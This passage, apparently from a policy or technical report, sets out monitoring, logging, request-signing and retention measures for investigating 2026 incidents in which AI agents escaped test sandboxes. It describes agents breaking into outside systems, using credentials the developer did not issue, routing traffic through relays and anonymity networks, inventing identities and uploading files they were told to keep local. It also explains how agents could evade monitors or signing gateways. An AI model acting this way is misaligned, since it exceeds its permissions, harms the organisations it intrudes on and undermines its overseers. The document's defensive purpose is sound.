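Together, these five rules would have covered most of the 2026 cases, provided that the monitoring included the right machines. No single rule would have caught every case.

| Alert when an agent | Cases it should have flagged | What it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects to an address outside the permitted list | Anthropic's and Meta's intrusions, and Hugging Face | Misuse of a permitted site | Few in sealed tests, many on the open web |
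| Uses a credential the developer didn't issue | Hugging Face, and the exposed key at Victoria's health department | Break-ins that need no credential | Sample passwords in web pages and tasks |
| Uploads or publishes anything outside | Anthropic's malicious package, AISI's code contribution, the 53 ChatGPT images | Reading and copying | Ordinary web forms and searches |
| Uses an anonymity network or another site as a relay | AISI's case, and the requests to the US Department of Education | Direct connections | Legitimate use of web archives |
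| Contacts many hosts, or one host many times | Anthropic's scan of 9,000 targets, and the German wiki | A short visit to one site | Large research tasks |

The first rule works best for a sealed test, which should make no outside connections. It would not have flagged the Moonshot AI case, because GitHub was on the permitted list for package maintenance. A narrower list of the individual packages the test needs would have helped.

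The third rule covers cases with no break-in. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI's models twice uploaded task material to public file-hosting services without asking the user, once to get citations and once to search for an image. In another case, agents told to use only local files put a workbook on public hosting services so that other agents could retrieve it.

False alarms take up staff time. Suppose a developer starts 90,000 sealed runs and 10,000 runs with web access each day. Configuration errors let 30 of the sealed runs connect to the outside. Among the web runs, the credential rule wrongly flags 0.5% and the upload rule wrongly flags 2%.

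| Rule | Alerts a day | Staff time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connection from a sealed run | 30 | 5 hours |
| Credential the developer didn't issue | 50 | 8 hours |
| Upload | 200 | 33 hours |
| **Total** | 280 | 47 hours, or about six people |

The 30 alerts from sealed runs are worth reviewing even if no agent did any harm, because each reveals a real gap in the containment. Grouping them by test environment would save work, since one configuration error can affect thousands of runs. Blocking every upload destination the task doesn't need would take less work than having people read 200 alerts a day.

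Some alerts can stop a run without waiting for a person. Anthropic's new monitors do this, and OpenAI has a similar rule for training, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Under OpenAI's rule, the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The developer loses one run if the alarm is false, but an agent that has reached the internet can't keep going while staff read the alert.

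If a model gets a lower score in training whenever it triggers a monitoring alert, it may learn to avoid the alert rather than the behaviour. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to reduce this risk. A developer could also leave flagged runs out of the training data.

### What the affected organisation should log

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed the 17,600 actions in their timeline from the intruding agents' own logs on a code sandbox. An organisation can't rely on having an intruder's logs, and most will have only what their own systems recorded.

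For a website, the essential fields are the time with its time zone, the visitor's IP address, the page or file requested, the result and the size of the response. Many servers record these by default but not the visitor's port number. RFC 6302, an internet standards document from 2011, recommends logging the port too, because several users can share one address. The port lets a developer match the entry to a single run.

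The organisation should also log successful logins, new accounts, changes to permissions, and reads of its most sensitive tables. It needs to keep a copy on another system, because an intruder who controls the server can delete the originals. The owner of a small site can ask the hosting company how long it keeps logs and download a copy every month.

AISI encourages UK organisations to sign up to Early Warning, a free service through which the National Cyber Security Centre tells them about possible attacks on their networks. This could help an organisation with no security staff, if the centre has received a relevant report.

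### Helping a website recognise an agent

A visitor can put any name in an ordinary web request, so the "oai" tags in the Department of Education case were only a lead. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The developer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key on its website. Each request from its agent carries the developer's domain, an expiry time and a signature made with the private key. The site receiving the request fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

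The general method for signing web requests became an internet standard, RFC 9421, in 2024, and a group at the Internet Engineering Task Force has been adapting it for bots under the name Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Amazon introduced signing for agents that use its cloud browser. Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon, which protect many websites from unwanted traffic, can check the signatures. These agents are customer products, but most of the intrusions of 2026 came from agents being trained or evaluated.

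A signature identifies the developer but not the run. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that links to information about it. A random number for each run would be enough to trace an intrusion. The website would record the number, and only the developer could connect it to a model, task or user. Using a new number for each run would also prevent websites from using it to track a person across visits.

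The website's owner then needs somewhere to send the number. Many companies publish an address for security reports, as Hugging Face did in its notice, but a developer could also offer to search its egress logs. The owner would submit a time, an address and any identifier, and the developer would answer that the visitor was its agent, that it wasn't, or that it can't tell from its records. To stop people from asking about other organisations' sites, the developer could ask the owner to prove control of the domain by placing a code on it.

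An agent operating outside its intended limits may not identify itself. AISI's agent used an anonymity network and invented identities, so it would probably not have signed its requests voluntarily. If the developer's gateway adds the signature as requests leave the network, the agent can't remove it. The gateway must be able to decrypt traffic to do this, which makes it a sensitive machine.

Gateway signing still fails when an agent reaches the internet by another route or sends its requests through someone else's server. The agents that used Modal's customer as a relay would have reached Hugging Face with no signature. A missing signature is therefore no evidence that the visitor was human or came from somewhere else, although a valid signature is good evidence of who sent a request. Signing would help most in cases like the Anthropic ones, where the agents used an open connection, provided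 their traffic passed through a signing gateway.

### Retention rules and the delays of 2026

Retention rules differ widely, and few apply to test runs. The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to be kept for at least six months. These rules usually wouldn't cover a model being tested before release, and the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone them. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to keep data on a serious incident for at least five years, but this helps only if the developer discovers the incident before deleting the logs.

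Memorandum M-21-31, which the White House budget office issued in 2021, requires US federal agencies to keep most logs for at least 30 months, the first 12 in readily searchable storage and the next 18 in cheaper storage. PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires 12 months, with the most recent three months available immediately. A 2024 guide to event logging from Australia's cyber security centre and its foreign partners sets no single period but warns that discovering an incident can take up to 18 months.

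The table shows whether logs from the first day of each intrusion would have survived until it was discovered. It includes the break-in at the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC), which did not involve agents, because that one took the longest to discover.

| Retention period | Services Australia (84 days) | Anthropic's April case (88 to 117 days) | Anthropic's January case (found in August) | UNMC (882 days) |
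|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, common practice | Yes, by 6 days | Only if it began at the very end of April | No | No |
| 6 months, EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 12 months, PCI DSS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30 months, US federal agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by about a month |

Keeping logs for six months would have lost all those from the January case, since even a log from 31 January would have expired on 31 July. Keeping them for twelve months would have covered all three agent cases. It would also have covered the oldest of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September 2026, which dated from October 2025, though OpenAI hasn't said when it found that one.

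A reasonable minimum is therefore 12 months for an affected organisation's logs and a developer's transcripts. The developer's egress logs and list of runs are worth keeping for 30 months because they are small, and because an affected organisation may ask about an intrusion long after the transcript has been deleted. Longer retention will also make the published averages look worse, as the earlier worked example of dwell times showed.

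Scheduled deletion has to stop when someone finds an intrusion or expects a lawsuit. According to ComplexDiscovery, the most serious US sanctions for losing electronic evidence apply only when a party intended to deprive the other side of it. A developer that follows a written deletion schedule is in a better position than one that deletes logs case by case, but only if it can suspend the schedule quickly.

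### What storage costs

AISI's 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, according to the security company NeuralTrust, or about 1,700 per run. Suppose the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 runs a day produces transcripts of that length, with 4 kilobytes per message. Assume storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, close to the list price of large cloud providers. Assume also that each run makes 200 outside connections, with 500 bytes of log for each, and moves 1 gigabyte of data in total.

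| Record | Size per run | Total after 12 months | Monthly cost at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress log | 0.1 MB | 3.7 TB | $73 |
| Transcripts | 6.8 MB | 248 TB | $5,000 |
| Full contents of network traffic | 1,000 MB | 36,500 TB | $730,000 |

Keeping the egress log for 30 months would cost about $180 a month, so cost is no reason to delete it after 90 days. The same isn't true of full traffic, which M-21-31 requires agencies to keep for only 72 hours. The transcript estimate is probably high because most runs are shorter than a hacking test. Compression would reduce it further, while images and very long tool results would increase it.

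A model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step. If the logging software saves that full input every time, a 6.8-megabyte transcript with 850 steps could grow to about 2.9 gigabytes. Saving each message once, along with the order in which the model saw the messages, avoids this.

Reading the logs costs much more than storing them. At the same storage price, the 50 petabytes in OpenAI's retrospective review would cost about $1 million a month to store, while the review costs more than $500,000 a day. A developer would save more by making its records easy to search than by storing fewer of them. For example, it could keep an index of every outside address and the runs that contacted it.

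### Privacy and data minimisation

Keeping transcripts for longer increases the amount of data a thief could steal, which may include a stranger's medical details, a customer's files or a working password. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. These limits can also apply to the affected organisation's logs, because a visitor's IP address often counts as personal data in the EU.

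Security is a legitimate reason to keep logs, but it doesn't justify keeping everything for years. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations normally keep security logs for between six months and a year. A developer subject to the GDPR would need a specific justification for keeping them for 30 months. It has a good justification for egress logs, which record where agents connected and contain little about anyone else. The justification is much weaker for complete transcripts of customers' conversations, so a developer should store those separately from records of test runs and delete them sooner.

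Restricting who can read the records reduces the risk without losing evidence. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents does this by showing people only the suspicious sessions. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly in custom or local set-ups. Although that share is small, people are most likely to have forgotten a safeguard in unusual set-ups.

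Passwords need special treatment. The developer can replace each one in the searchable transcript with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute. Staff can still check whether a particular password appears in other runs, which is how OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records. The full transcript stays encrypted, and two people must approve opening it.

When an agent has copied personal data, the developer should immediately isolate the data and ask the affected organisation what to do with it. Once the organisation has what it needs for its investigation, the developer can delete the contents and keep the file's name, size and hash. Deletion needn't break a chained log if the chain uses a keyed hash of the contents instead of the contents. An ordinary hash would be less safe, because someone could guess a short entry, such as a phone number, and check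 the guess against the hash.

### Dividing the work with a contractor

Anthropic believed the tests had no internet connection, which it blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular. The companies might have caught the misunderstanding if they had agreed on a written record of the configuration before the first run. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers.

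Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default, the agent runs in a sandbox with no outside connection except to the model. The tester verifies this before each evaluation, states the permitted targets in the prompt, and monitors the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity live. If a run goes outside its scope, the monitor ends it and alerts a person. The published practices don't include a retention period, so the contract should specify one.

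| Task | Developer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Approves the list and keeps every version | Proposes the list and checks for real names and domains before each run |
| Run records | Issues the run number and records the model version | Attaches the number to every log entry |
| Transcripts | Keeps them for 12 months | Sends a full copy, then deletes its own when the contract allows |
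| Egress log | Receives a live copy and keeps it for 30 months | Operates the gateway |
| Alerts | Has someone on call who can contact the affected organisation | Stops the run and tells the developer at once |
| Proof against tampering | Stores the contractor's latest hashes | Stores the developer's latest hashes |

The developer should receive a copy of the egress log because a contractor can lose its records, go out of business or have reason to play down its mistake. Exchanging hashes protects the contractor too, since the developer can't later change its transcripts to shift the blame.

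Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Staff can't read much of the logs in that time, so the configuration check and the alerts have to be automatic. The contract should also set the rules for sharing logs after an incident and entitle the affected organisation to the relevant entries.

When the tester is independent, as AISI is, the model's developer may see only the requests that reach its servers, while the tester has the egress log. The developer's server usually assigns each request an identifier. If the tester saves that identifier with the run number, the tester and developer can match their records in minutes, and the affected organisation needs to ask only one of them.
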